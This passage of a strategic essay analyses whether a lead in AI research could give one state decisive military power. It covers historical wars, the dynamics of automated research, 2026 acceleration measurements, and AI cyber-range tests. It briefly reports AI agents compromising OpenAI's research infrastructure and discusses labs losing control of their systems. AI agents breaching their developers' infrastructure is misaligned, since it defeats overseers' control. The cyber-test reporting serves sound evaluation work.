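Fix (2026) argues in *The Business of War and the Mismeasurement of Military Might* that military spending, though it seems a more direct measure of force than GDP, cannot distinguish a powerful army from a well-paid one. American military spending in 2025 was ten times its Second World War peak in unadjusted dollars, 56 per cent of the peak after adjusting for consumer prices, and 19 per cent when measured by how many average American incomes it could pay. This is the Baumol effect again, since an army in a richer country has to pay each soldier more.

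Fix therefore treats high incomes as a burden on an army, while Beckley treats them as a source of strength. Both can be right, because a rich country benefits from its wealth when it conscripts its citizens and gives them plenty of machines, as the Allies did, but has to pay a lot for each soldier when it needs many volunteers.

Fix also compares the American military's share of world income with its share of world energy use, and estimates that spending may overstate its power by a factor of more than seven. But energy use is a poor measure of military power. A guided bomb can destroy a bridge that once took hundreds of bombers to destroy, and Fix's measure would count the fuel saved as a loss of power.

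Fix's main example is the 2026 war between the United States and Iran. The United States had outspent Iran about 126 to 1 in 2024, yet Fix judged in May 2026 that it had achieved none of its aims. He points to Iranian drones that cost as little as $20,000 each and carry up to 100 pounds of explosive. But even if American spending is divided by seven and Iran's is left unchanged, the United States still spent 18 times as much as Iran, so mismeasured spending is unlikely to be the main explanation. More likely, the United States could hit targets but found it hard to use that ability to make Iran's government do what it wanted.

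The Second World War shows more clearly that higher military spending did not always produce more weapons. Harrison's figures imply that Germany's military spending in 1942 was roughly one and a half times that of the Soviet Union, the poorer country. Yet the Soviet Union built four times as many tanks as Germany that year and nearly twice as many combat aircraft. Germany was also building submarines, but the Soviet Union built more tanks and aircraft because its production methods were better. Harrison stresses that Soviet factories mass-produced a few standard designs, whereas German firms still relied on skilled craftsmen and kept changing their designs.

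### Near-equal opponents and the Gulf War

Someone who expects AI to give one state an enormous lead can reply that the world wars are the wrong test, because numbers are bound to matter more when weapons are similar. In Harrison's list, the fastest American fighter was only 16 per cent faster than the fastest Japanese one. Broadberry and Harrison themselves say that economic resources mattered more in the two world wars than in any period before or since, partly because nuclear weapons later let any rich or large country buy devastating force for a few billion dollars.

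The gap was much larger in the Gulf War of 1991, when the coalition destroyed about a hundred Iraqi tanks for each one it lost. A gap that large would have more than cancelled the Allied advantage in tanks in the Second World War, even under Lanchester's rule.

The coalition lost fewer than one soldier in 3,000, less than a twentieth of the German rate in Poland and France in 1939 and 1940. In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), the political scientist Stephen Biddle argues that losses were this low because new technology and a large difference in skill multiplied each other's effects, not because of technology alone. American tanks had thermal sights, which detect heat and work through darkness and blowing sand. Iraqi crews made these sights far more useful by failing to post proper lookouts and by piling sand around their tanks, which revealed their positions without stopping American shells.

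A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the idea. An attacker fires at 100 defending tanks. A competent army leaves 20 of them exposed and a careless one leaves 90. Older sights lead to hits on 30 per cent of exposed tanks and 10 per cent of hidden ones. For newer sights the figures are 90 and 20 per cent. The number of tanks lost is then:

| | Competent defender | Careless defender |
|---|---|---|
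| Older sights | 14 | 28 |
| Newer sights | 34 | 83 |

Carelessness alone doubles the losses and better sights alone raise them about two and a half times, but the two together raise them sixfold.

Biddle notes that American marines fought in older M60 tanks, without the best armour and sights, and still lost very few men. This is useful evidence against explanations based only on the newest tanks, but the marines also had air support and faced a demoralised enemy. In Biddle's computer simulations of one of the main tank battles, American losses rose sharply when the Iraqis stopped making their mistakes, and also when the Americans did not have their most advanced equipment. Because one side had so many advantages, it is not possible to tell from this war alone how much each contributed.

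If Biddle is right, the 100 to 1 loss ratio poorly predicts losses in a war between great powers. A competent rival would hide, disperse and learn, so it would lose far fewer tanks to the same technology. AI couldn't make that rival careless, though it might improve the leader's planning and training as well as its weapons.

The coalition was also far richer than Iraq, so Israel's victory in 1967 is a better test of whether a smaller power can win quickly. Israel, with fewer than 3 million people, took six days to defeat Egypt, Syria and Jordan, which together had almost 40 million. Its aircraft were not a generation ahead, and it won mainly through surprise and training. It took a lot of land but could not dictate to the governments it had beaten, and two of them attacked it again six years later.

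### Vietnam and Afghanistan

In Vietnam and Afghanistan, the United States failed despite having the larger economy, higher income per head and better weapons, so any index based on resources would have predicted the wrong winner.

American aircraft dropped more bombs on Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia than they had in all of the Second World War. About 58,000 Americans died, as did far more of their opponents. The United States withdrew its forces in 1973, and North Vietnam conquered the South two years later. The Soviet Union and China supplied the North with weapons from factories the United States could not bomb without risking a much larger war. The United States also kept its ground troops from invading the North because it feared China would intervene.

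In Afghanistan, a narrow lead at first brought success. In late 2001 a few hundred American soldiers and intelligence officers, working with local militias and directing air strikes, helped bring down the Taliban government in about two months. Like Cortés, they joined an existing war and gave one side the advantage. The United States then spent nearly twenty years trying to keep an allied government in power, at one point with about 100,000 troops. The Taliban retook Kabul in August 2021 as the Americans were leaving.

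These were limited wars. By a common estimate, the Afghan war cost $2.3 trillion, or about 0.7 per cent of American GDP a year. In 1943 and 1944, the United States devoted more than 40 per cent of its national income to war. The United States could have done far more damage in Afghanistan, but it wanted a friendly government that could survive without foreign troops, and more destruction would not have produced one. Its opponents also cared more about the outcome and could wait.

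The two failures therefore provide little evidence about whether a superior power can disarm a rival state, but much better evidence about how hard it is to rule a hostile population. A leader with advanced AI would face the same difficulty unless its systems could replace the soldiers, police and local officials that an occupation needs.

### The gaps on record

In the world wars, industrial powers usually led one another by a year or two in any given weapon, and the winning coalition had about two to five times its opponents' output. In the Gulf War, the American-led coalition had a lead of 20 to 30 years, by Aschenbrenner's estimate, over a much poorer and badly trained opponent. The United States had the world's largest economy during its four-year nuclear monopoly.

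No state has fought a modern war with a lead of ten years or more in military technology over a competent industrial rival whose economy was as large or larger. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine automated research fitting ten years of AI development into one, which would create a gap of that size if the results carried over to weapons.

Aircraft give some idea of how much difference ten years can make. The Gloster Gladiator, a biplane that entered British service in 1937, flew at about 410 kilometres an hour, less than half the speed of the Messerschmitt 262, which entered service seven years later. An air force of jets would probably have beaten one of biplanes with very few losses, and output ratios of two or three to one would have been a poor guide to the result. But the jet force would first have needed enough aircraft, durable engines and fuel.

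## How large a lead in AI research could become, and how long it could last

A head start of a few months in AI might produce a ten-year technology gap between competent industrial rivals, which would be unprecedented. This could happen if AI research were automated, meaning that AI systems improved AI systems with little or no human labour. A laboratory that achieved this could run thousands of copies of its best automated researcher day and night, and use each improvement they found to make better copies, while its rivals still depended on human researchers.

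### Six months at ten times the pace

Suppose two developers have been advancing at the same speed, one of them six months ahead. The leader automates its research and begins to progress ten times as fast. Six months later the rival reaches the level at which the leader automated, and by then the leader has made five years of progress at the old pace. More generally,

$$G = s \times L$$

where *L* is the time between the two developers' automation, *s* is how many times faster research runs once automated, and *G* is the gap in years of ordinary progress.

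When the rival automates its research too, the gap stops growing. The leader is still five years ahead at the ordinary pace, but the rival now makes that much progress in six months, so it matches each of the leader's advances six months later.

The rival may also speed up before it reaches full automation. If its weaker AI already triples the pace of its research, it reaches full automation in two months instead of six. By then the leader has had only two months at ten times the ordinary pace, so it is 20 months of ordinary progress ahead instead of five years.

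A tenfold speed-up is also a lot to expect, because some parts of research are hard to hurry. A training run on a given set of chips can take weeks, however clever the system that designed it. If a share *u* of research time cannot be shortened and AI does everything else *m* times faster, the overall speed-up is

$$s = \frac{1}{u + (1-u)/m}$$

With AI that does its part of the work 100 times faster, the results are:

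| Share of research time that AI cannot shorten | Overall speed-up | Value of a six-month head start |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 times | 25 years |
| 10% | 9 times | 4.6 years |
| 30% | 3.3 times | 1.6 years |
| 50% | 2 times | 1 year |

In the last row, even an infinitely fast AI would hardly improve the result, because scarce inputs limit AI research just as they limit whole economies and armies. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains that AI research needs both thinking and computing power for experiments. If the two are complements, so that more of one is of little use without more of the other, a laboratory with unlimited AI researchers runs short of computing power and its progress stops accelerating. (The formula above assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between the two.) If good researchers can instead learn the same things from fewer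 or smaller experiments, the limit may be much higher.

Experts disagree widely about which is true. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes the disagreement to a lack of strong evidence, since earlier studies relied on flawed data and models. It also warns that companies might focus on automating AI research instead of selling AI to the wider economy, and that progress could then accelerate before most people noticed.

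### Whether each improvement speeds up the next

The speed-up might also change over time, because better AI does better research but the remaining improvements may be harder to find. Suppose a developer's AI becomes twice as good at research in the first six months after automation. Each further doubling might take about 30 per cent less time than the one before if the gains in ability outweigh the growing difficulty, or twice as long if they don't.

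| | Leader after 18 months | Rival, six months behind | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings get faster | 68 times its starting level | 5.8 times | 12 to 1 |
| Doublings get slower | 4 times | 3 times | 1.3 to 1 |

At six months, the leader's advantage is 2 to 1 in both cases. A year later, it has grown to 12 to 1 in the first case and shrunk to 1.3 to 1 in the second, even though the rival follows the leader's path six months behind in both. The growth in the top row cannot continue for long, since it would imply infinitely good AI after about 20 months. Some limit, probably computing power, would stop it sooner.

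So a six-month lead between two laboratories could be worth very little or a great deal, and we can't tell which from the length of the lead alone.

### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if AI progress were gradual and many projects took part. He assumed that AI would resemble the industrial revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. He thought a great power with a 30-year lead in technology could have defeated the rest of the world at that revolution's pace. At the higher speed, a lead of about four months to three years should be enough. Technology companies often have leads of that length.

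He later found a mistake in the argument and recommended against including the essay in a collection of the year's best. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA is short for decisive strategic advantage), he explains that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. He compares two projects to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. If one enters the ramp three seconds after the other, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind.

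If most ideas are public, a project's lead in time shrinks as research speeds up. A project with 300 secret ideas in a field that produces 100 a year is three years ahead. If the field speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year and nearly all of them are available to everyone, the same 300 secrets give a lead of about four months. To keep its three-year lead, the project would have to find new secrets ten times as fast. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping the lead would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century.

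The correction is right, but a shorter lead is not necessarily a weaker one. A state's power over its rival depends on how much better its technology is, while the time lead determines how long it has to use that power. One reader asked whether dominance should depend on ideas instead of calendar time, and Kokotajlo replied that it might. In the tenfold example, the leader has technology five years ahead of its rival's and six months to use it. A laboratory can copy software much faster than the United States could make atomic bombs, but six months is very little time for anything that requires a factory.

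Kokotajlo still held to two parts of his case. He thought that the lead needed for dominance shrinks as progress speeds up, and that a single company doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start would probably get far enough ahead. Christiano had agreed that a major power might pull ahead and win a war easily, but did not expect this of a company. Kokotajlo answered that he imagined the company gaining control of its government, not fighting it.

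### Copying at human speed

Kokotajlo thinks a lead could survive mainly because leaks and spying happen at human speed. AI might make research 10 or 100 times faster, but people would still change jobs, gossip and steal documents at about the old rate. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still tested its first bomb four years after the United States. If a secret takes a year to leak from a laboratory that works at ten times the ordinary pace, the laboratory has by then made ten years' worth of ordinary progress. Kokotajlo later added that a laboratory staffed by AI would have few people who knew anything worth stealing.

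Tom Davidson's argument about outgrowing the world depends on how fast technology spreads. He did not see why AI would speed up invention more than copying. An engineer copying a product can take it apart, read what its maker has published and use AI to work out the rest, so copying should be easier than inventing.

Kokotajlo and Davidson were imagining different rivals. Kokotajlo imagined people without comparable AI, who would need months or years to understand a product that was already obsolete. Davidson expected other countries to have good AI of their own or to buy it from the leader. Kokotajlo accepted that copying might speed up almost as much as invention if both sides had equally good AI. Davidson accepted that after very fast progress, a six-month lead might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast, and that a follower might then copy too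 slowly to catch up. But he expected followers to get similar AI once the leader's software stopped improving so quickly. That might still be early enough to catch up if factories and robots took years to build.

The disagreement is therefore partly about what the leader sells. Davidson thought that companies had probably given away more by selling and publishing than they had lost to spies. A leader that keeps its best AI to itself avoids this but loses the income from selling it, and Christiano thought that loss would leave the leader short of money and equipment. Computing power also matters. Kokotajlo considered a small country six months ahead but with less than a tenth of its rival's computing power, and concluded that the rival would catch up quickly.

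*Against racing to AGI* raises a more direct threat to the lead, which is that a rival might steal the model. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. On a common five-level security scale, a laboratory at level 5 can stop a well-resourced state that makes the theft a top priority. According to the paper, AI companies are at level 2 or 3 and could not reach level 4 or 5 with a quick fix over a few months.

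Repeated theft would limit the lead. A rival that stole the latest weights every three months would never be more than three months of the leader's work behind. If the leader were working at ten times the ordinary pace, that gap would be at most two and a half years of ordinary progress. The rival would also need enough chips to run the model and enough skill to improve it. AI might eventually make such thefts much harder, but that depends on whether it helps defenders more than attackers.

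If dominance requires a large gap, as the paper suggests, the leader might need a system at capability level 30 when its rival's is at level 15. That gap would be hard to reach if each addition of computing power and data brought a smaller gain than the last, because the follower could then improve more easily than the leader. More efficient training methods could make the gap easier to reach, especially if each new system found even better methods.

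Very fast research could also cause the leader to lose control of its own systems, and then no human group would have the advantage. A leader that notices the danger may have to stop. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had compromised its research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's September report *Research acceleration* (2026), it paused one kind of training, reinforcement learning, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. A leader working at ten times the ordinary pace would lose 20 weeks of ordinary progress in a two-week pause.

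### How much AI sped up research in 2026

The size and duration of a lead depend on how much AI accelerates research, and the leading laboratories have started to publish figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that Claude, the company's model, led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised.

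The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, describes how Anthropic reached this figure. The company collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records and internal messages for July and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate copy of Claude graded the result on a six-step scale from no AI to full autonomy. No category reached full autonomy, but AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent of the work.

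The 26 per cent is a share of work, not a gain in speed. If Claude did that share instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would speed up by only about a third. Claude's help with other tasks should add to this, but the measure doesn't show how much. Claude also graded its own contribution, which is a weakness even if the copy that did the grading worked separately.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the speed of AI progress at Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed employees and studied internal data. They found that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

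Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) cautions that other reasonable ways of analysing the data produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast. Including every developer's models reduced the figure to 1.4, though METR thought Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, which would mean AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

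Anthropic's public and private accounts also differed slightly. In August the company said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version the company put its central estimate just below a twofold speedup and called a higher figure plausible. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), thought the models Anthropic had in July might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

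OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports how often the company's agents succeeded without help, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises the results. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Some of this improvement may have come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over. Success also varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models.

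In a survey by OpenAI, its researchers gave a median answer that they would give up 40 per cent of their team's headcount to keep the agents. Taken literally, that makes a person with agents worth about 1.7 people without them. This happens to match the estimate for Anthropic, but it rests on about a hundred people's answers to a hypothetical question, and it measures how useful they find the agents, not how fast AI improves.

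The amount of AI labour is a much worse guide to the pace of research. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every day that its people worked, but nobody suggested that research was going four times as fast. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate, which is an example of the Baumol effect, and it expects computing power to be another constraint. It still aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

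By OpenAI's count, its researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than in any other month since the count began in January 2025. But the company's computing power had grown a great deal too, so the agents may not account for all of the increase. In the six months to July, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours.

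Doing tasks that people choose is also easier than deciding what to try. In OpenAI's September figures, high-level planning was still a tiny share of what the agents produced. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff criticised the agents' judgement about research. They said that the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed had come from people, but that the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would stay better than agents at having ideas.

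If AI makes research 1.9 times as fast, as METR estimates, a six-month lead is worth about 11 months of ordinary progress, and less if the rival's research is speeding up too. That is far short of five years. But Claude's share of leading roles rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, so an estimate from October 2026 may soon be out of date.

### How far followers trail

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so a rival with enough chips can use AI at least as good as the best of these models. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best public models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

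One way followers keep up is distillation. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer doesn't need the stronger model's weights or details of its training. The method is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models.

*Against racing to AGI* mentions accusations that developers have already distilled competitors' models through ordinary customer access. It warns that a leader could lose a substantial part of its lead this way, even if no one steals its weights.

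If followers rely heavily on distillation, the gap between released models is a poor guide to how far behind they would be if the leader stopped selling access. Distillation requires querying the leader's model, so if a laboratory kept its best system for internal research, its rivals would have to learn from older models, steal the weights or make the same discoveries themselves. Even with access, a follower that took three months to distil each new model would be far behind a leader progressing at ten times the old pace, because those three months would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

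Comparisons of public models also miss systems that companies have not released. OpenAI's mathematical results in October came from an internal model, and The Rundown AI notes that laboratories can use a new model before anyone outside has it. If a leader uses a model internally for four months before release, and the best open-weight model is six months behind the released version, the leader is ten months ahead of what its rivals can download. Its lead over a rival company may be smaller, because that company may have a better unreleased model of its own.

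Outsiders would find it hard to see either gap widen. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and described this as removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A company whose lead was growing quickly would have even more reason to withhold such evidence.

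## Whether superiority in cyber operations can be decisive

A laboratory with a growing secret lead in AI could probably use it against a rival soonest through cyber operations, which use computer networks to spy on an opponent or to disrupt and damage its systems. The laboratory could use a better model in these operations without first building a shipyard or munitions plant. Outsiders also already measure what AI can do in this field.

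### From a flaw to an effect

An attacker first has to find a flaw in software or in its setup. It uses the flaw to gain access, keeps that access long enough to learn how the network works, and then causes an effect, such as copying secrets or stopping a machine. A state could lead at one of these stages and fail at another. A routine update may remove the flaw, or the computer the attacker reaches may have no connection to the ones that matter. A defender may notice the intruder and shut it out. Even an attacker who can switch off a pump achieves little if an engineer can restart it by hand.

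Spying may require only one successful intrusion, but disarming a rival requires many at once. Suppose an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of disabling each of 50 separate military networks. It will disable 45 on average, but all 50 only about once in 200 attempts. Real networks share software, so one flaw might expose many of them at once, though one update might also fix it in all of them.

### The Zero Energy test

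The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes its hardest range so far. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an easier one, a small and weakly defended network with a way in that AISI had planted. Zero Energy has stronger defences and no planted way in. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and Britain's cyber defence agency, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), reviewed the design. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

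| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

Both successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its ranges before. Excluding the cost of training the model, attacks on 10,000 similar networks at $168 each would cost $1.7 million, roughly the price of one cruise missile.

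Several conditions limit what the test can show. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains, Zero Energy had automatic security controls but no staff watching for and responding to intruders. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup mistake also gave the models access to some internal systems from the start, though no passwords, so the test is better evidence about moving through a network than about breaking into one. Because the models attacked the same network in every run, we can't infer from a perfect score how many other networks they could defeat.

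AISI had also turned off the safeguards that make the public models refuse to help with hacking. This matters a lot for predicting what criminals can do with those models, but much less for predicting what a government or laboratory could do with a model it controlled.

The lack of human defenders matters more, because the models seem to be weak at staying hidden. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 100 per cent of its tests of finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests of evading detection, Astra scored 52 per cent and Sol 51 per cent. Irregular also found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This doesn't necessarily contradict AISI's result, since Irregular may have used harder targets and may have started the models without a foothold.

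AISI thinks its results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical", the company's highest level of cyber risk. According to OpenAI, a model can qualify by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. A model could pass this demanding test of breaking into systems without being able to disable a country.

The NCSC was more cautious. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* quotes the agency as calling it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise the networks of some British companies, especially those that neglect basic precautions. The agency thought defenders could probably detect such attacks, and did not consider the test proof that AI could reliably defeat any hardened organisation.

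There is less evidence about physical effects. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed an AISI cyber range simulating an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had done so.

### Who repairs faster

A security flaw helps an attacker only until the defender repairs it, so AI that finds flaws can help either side. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 publicly recorded flaws in 2026 by 13 November, compared with about 48,000 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, but the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent.

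The number of flaws discovered has doubled and the share exploited has held steady, so about twice as many flaws have been exploited, 1,363 so far in 2026. This doesn't mean that attacks have doubled, because attackers may use one flaw thousands of times and another only once. Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) that in early November British officials had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the rise in discoveries.

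Large software makers are fixing flaws at record speed. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in November that major technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update. The developers of Linux, the operating system most servers run on, had fixed over a thousand in the previous month.

Volunteers and small teams maintain much of the world's other software, and they are struggling to keep up with reports of flaws. Since April, Anthropic's Project Glasswing has used the company's strongest models to look for flaws in important software. By 2 November it had listed 37,966 possible flaws. Outside reviewers had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). Anthropic's public ledger showed that about 5,000 had been reported to maintainers and only 217 of those, roughly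 4 per cent, had been fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) points out that the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings since early September but only 15 fixes.

The ledger probably makes repair look slower than it is. VulnCheck found 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, twice the number of fixes in the ledger. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. Some findings also don't need fixing. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being security flaws. But Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) acknowledges that the company can find possible flaws much faster than people can check them.

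Repairing software flaws quickly can matter more than finding them quickly. Suppose an attacker secretly knows 20 flaws in a rival's software, and the rival finds 80 per cent of all the flaws in it. If the rival repairs 90 per cent of what it finds, about six of the attacker's 20 will survive. If it repairs only 4 per cent, about 19 will survive. Six may still be enough to get in somewhere, so faster repair reduces the attacker's choice of targets long before it makes attacks impossible.

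Repairs can also help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, then attack anyone who has not installed the update. Among flaws that attackers exploited, the median time from publication to exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. The NCSC now wants organisations to update internet-facing systems within hours.

Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks AI favours attackers for now because they can let it work more freely (reported in Martin 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker whose AI breaks something in a stranger's network can try elsewhere, whereas a hospital can't let an AI system change its computers without making sure they will still work. This advantage might shrink as defensive AI becomes more reliable, but old equipment that nobody can update would remain.

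A state with a large lead could repair its own systems first and keep the flaws in its rival's systems secret, but rivals use much of the same software. Getting a flaw in Linux repaired protects the rival too, while keeping it secret leaves the leader's own banks and power companies exposed. Secrecy carries little risk when nobody else will find the flaw for years. But open-weight models trail the best ones by four to six months, and the NCSC expects them to have similar cyber abilities during 2027. If a state with a six-month lead kept flaws secret, others could soon find them and use them against it.

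### Why a successful attack may not bring control

In *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013), the political scientist Erik Gartzke argues that people overestimate cyberattacks because they consider how much damage an attacker could do but not what it would gain. Victims can usually restore disabled computers, so an attacker benefits mainly if it uses the interruption to achieve something lasting. Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in 1941 to gain time for its conquests in Southeast Asia. A cyber version of that attack, without an invasion to follow, would achieve little besides angering a powerful enemy.

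Cyber attacks are also hard to use as threats. An attacker may have to show how it could shut down a rival's power grid before the rival believes it, and the rival can then repair the flaw. A nuclear power can test a bomb without teaching anyone to defend against it. An attacker also can't make demands while hiding its identity. Gartzke concludes that cyber operations will mostly help states that are already strong, because those states have the forces to exploit a temporary advantage.

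Lennart Maschmeyer reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021). An attacker has to work secretly inside systems that somebody else designed, which makes it hard to achieve speed, intense effects and control at once. Improving one tends to worsen the others. Maschmeyer tests this on five Russian operations against Ukraine and finds that the trade-off limited the strategic value of all five.

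In December 2015, after months inside the networks of three Ukrainian power companies, Russian hackers cut the electricity to about 225,000 customers. Workers drove to the substations, closed the switches by hand and restored power within about six hours. The attackers had kept control of the operation, but it was slow and its effects were mild. The NotPetya attack of June 2017 was far more destructive, wiping computers across Ukraine, but it then spread around the world, including to Russian companies. Although it caused about $10 billion of damage by an American estimate, Ukraine made no concessions.

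The United States and Israel are widely thought to have used a program called Stuxnet against Iran's nuclear plant at Natanz. It caused lasting physical damage, probably destroying about 1,000 centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium.

These cases are weaker evidence about the most a cyber campaign could do. No state has tried to disable a great power's government, armed forces and industry all at once, and human hackers did the work in every case. If a shortage of skilled labour limited these campaigns, much better AI might produce different results.

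### What AI changes

AI weakens Maschmeyer's trade-off where it depends on a shortage of skilled people. A team of experts can study only a few networks at a time, but a laboratory with enough computers can study thousands by assigning a copy of its model to each. The median time on Zero Energy fell from 42.6 hours with one OpenAI model to 15.4 hours with the next, which suggests how fast the time needed to prepare an attack might shrink. Attackers could then prepare quickly without taking less care.

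Cheap repetition also makes temporary effects more valuable. If each attack disables a system for *D* hours and the attacker then needs *T* hours to get back in, the share of time the system is out of action is

$$\frac{D}{D+T}$$

An attacker that needs six months to prepare a six-hour outage, as in Ukraine, keeps the power off about 0.1 per cent of the time. If it could return in 15.4 hours, the share would be 28 per cent, which would seriously harm a power grid. The comparison is unfair to the defenders, because the 15.4 hours comes from a simulated office network, and a grid operator who had lost power twice would disconnect the computers and run the substations by hand. But an attacker that finds new ways in faster than its rival can close them could impose something like a blockade.

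A large lead would also help with Gartzke's problem of credible threats. An attacker with only one way into a power grid loses it by demonstrating it, but an attacker with 500 could reveal one, let the rival close it and still have 499. The rival would then believe the threat, though it could respond by disconnecting its most important systems instead of giving way.

The attacks that organisations report are much less sophisticated. In November the NCSC described a "marked rise" in AI-driven attacks since September (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). Criminals were combining hacking tools with cheap open models, and none of the weaknesses they exploited was new. So far AI has mainly increased the speed and number of ordinary attacks. The NCSC expects this to continue, without AI fundamentally changing what hostile states and criminals want (*The impact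 of AI on cyber threat*, 2026).

AI also doesn't remove the need for physical action after a cyberattack, because better software can't occupy a city or collect its taxes. Some information an attacker needs, such as how a power company's staff will react in an emergency, may not be on any computer, and the attacker can't rehearse against a system it has never seen.

### Alone or in support

Cyber superiority alone would therefore probably not make a great power submit. The American officers who studied the Trojan war plan in 1949 did not expect even 133 atomic bombs to make the Soviet government give in, and losing electricity and computers is usually less terrible than losing cities. A long blackout could kill many people, but it may also make the government under attack more determined. A nuclear-armed government could retaliate unless the attacker had also disabled its nuclear command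 systems.

Cyber superiority is more likely to be decisive when it supports armed forces. An attacker that disables a rival's air defences for a day can use its aircraft to destroy them permanently in that time. But its forces have to be good enough to take the opportunity. About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems, some of which the Ukrainian military relied on. Ukrainian forces found other ways to communicate, and the Russian army failed to take Kyiv.

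A cyber attack might also support a lead in AI research, even if its effects were temporary. If a leader's research is running at ten times the ordinary pace, an attack that stops its rival's work for two months adds 20 months of ordinary progress to the gap. The leader would not need to invade anyone or make any demands, and it might be able to hide its part in the attack. It could also steal its rival's best ideas, which the rival could not reverse by repairing its systems.

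Sabotage of this kind is more likely to be decisive than an attempt to frighten a government into surrender, but it only enlarges a lead in research. The leader would still have to turn that lead into power over its rival, and the rival could retaliate with missiles against the leader's data centres if it traced the attack.

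## What new weapons would have to do against nuclear-armed rivals

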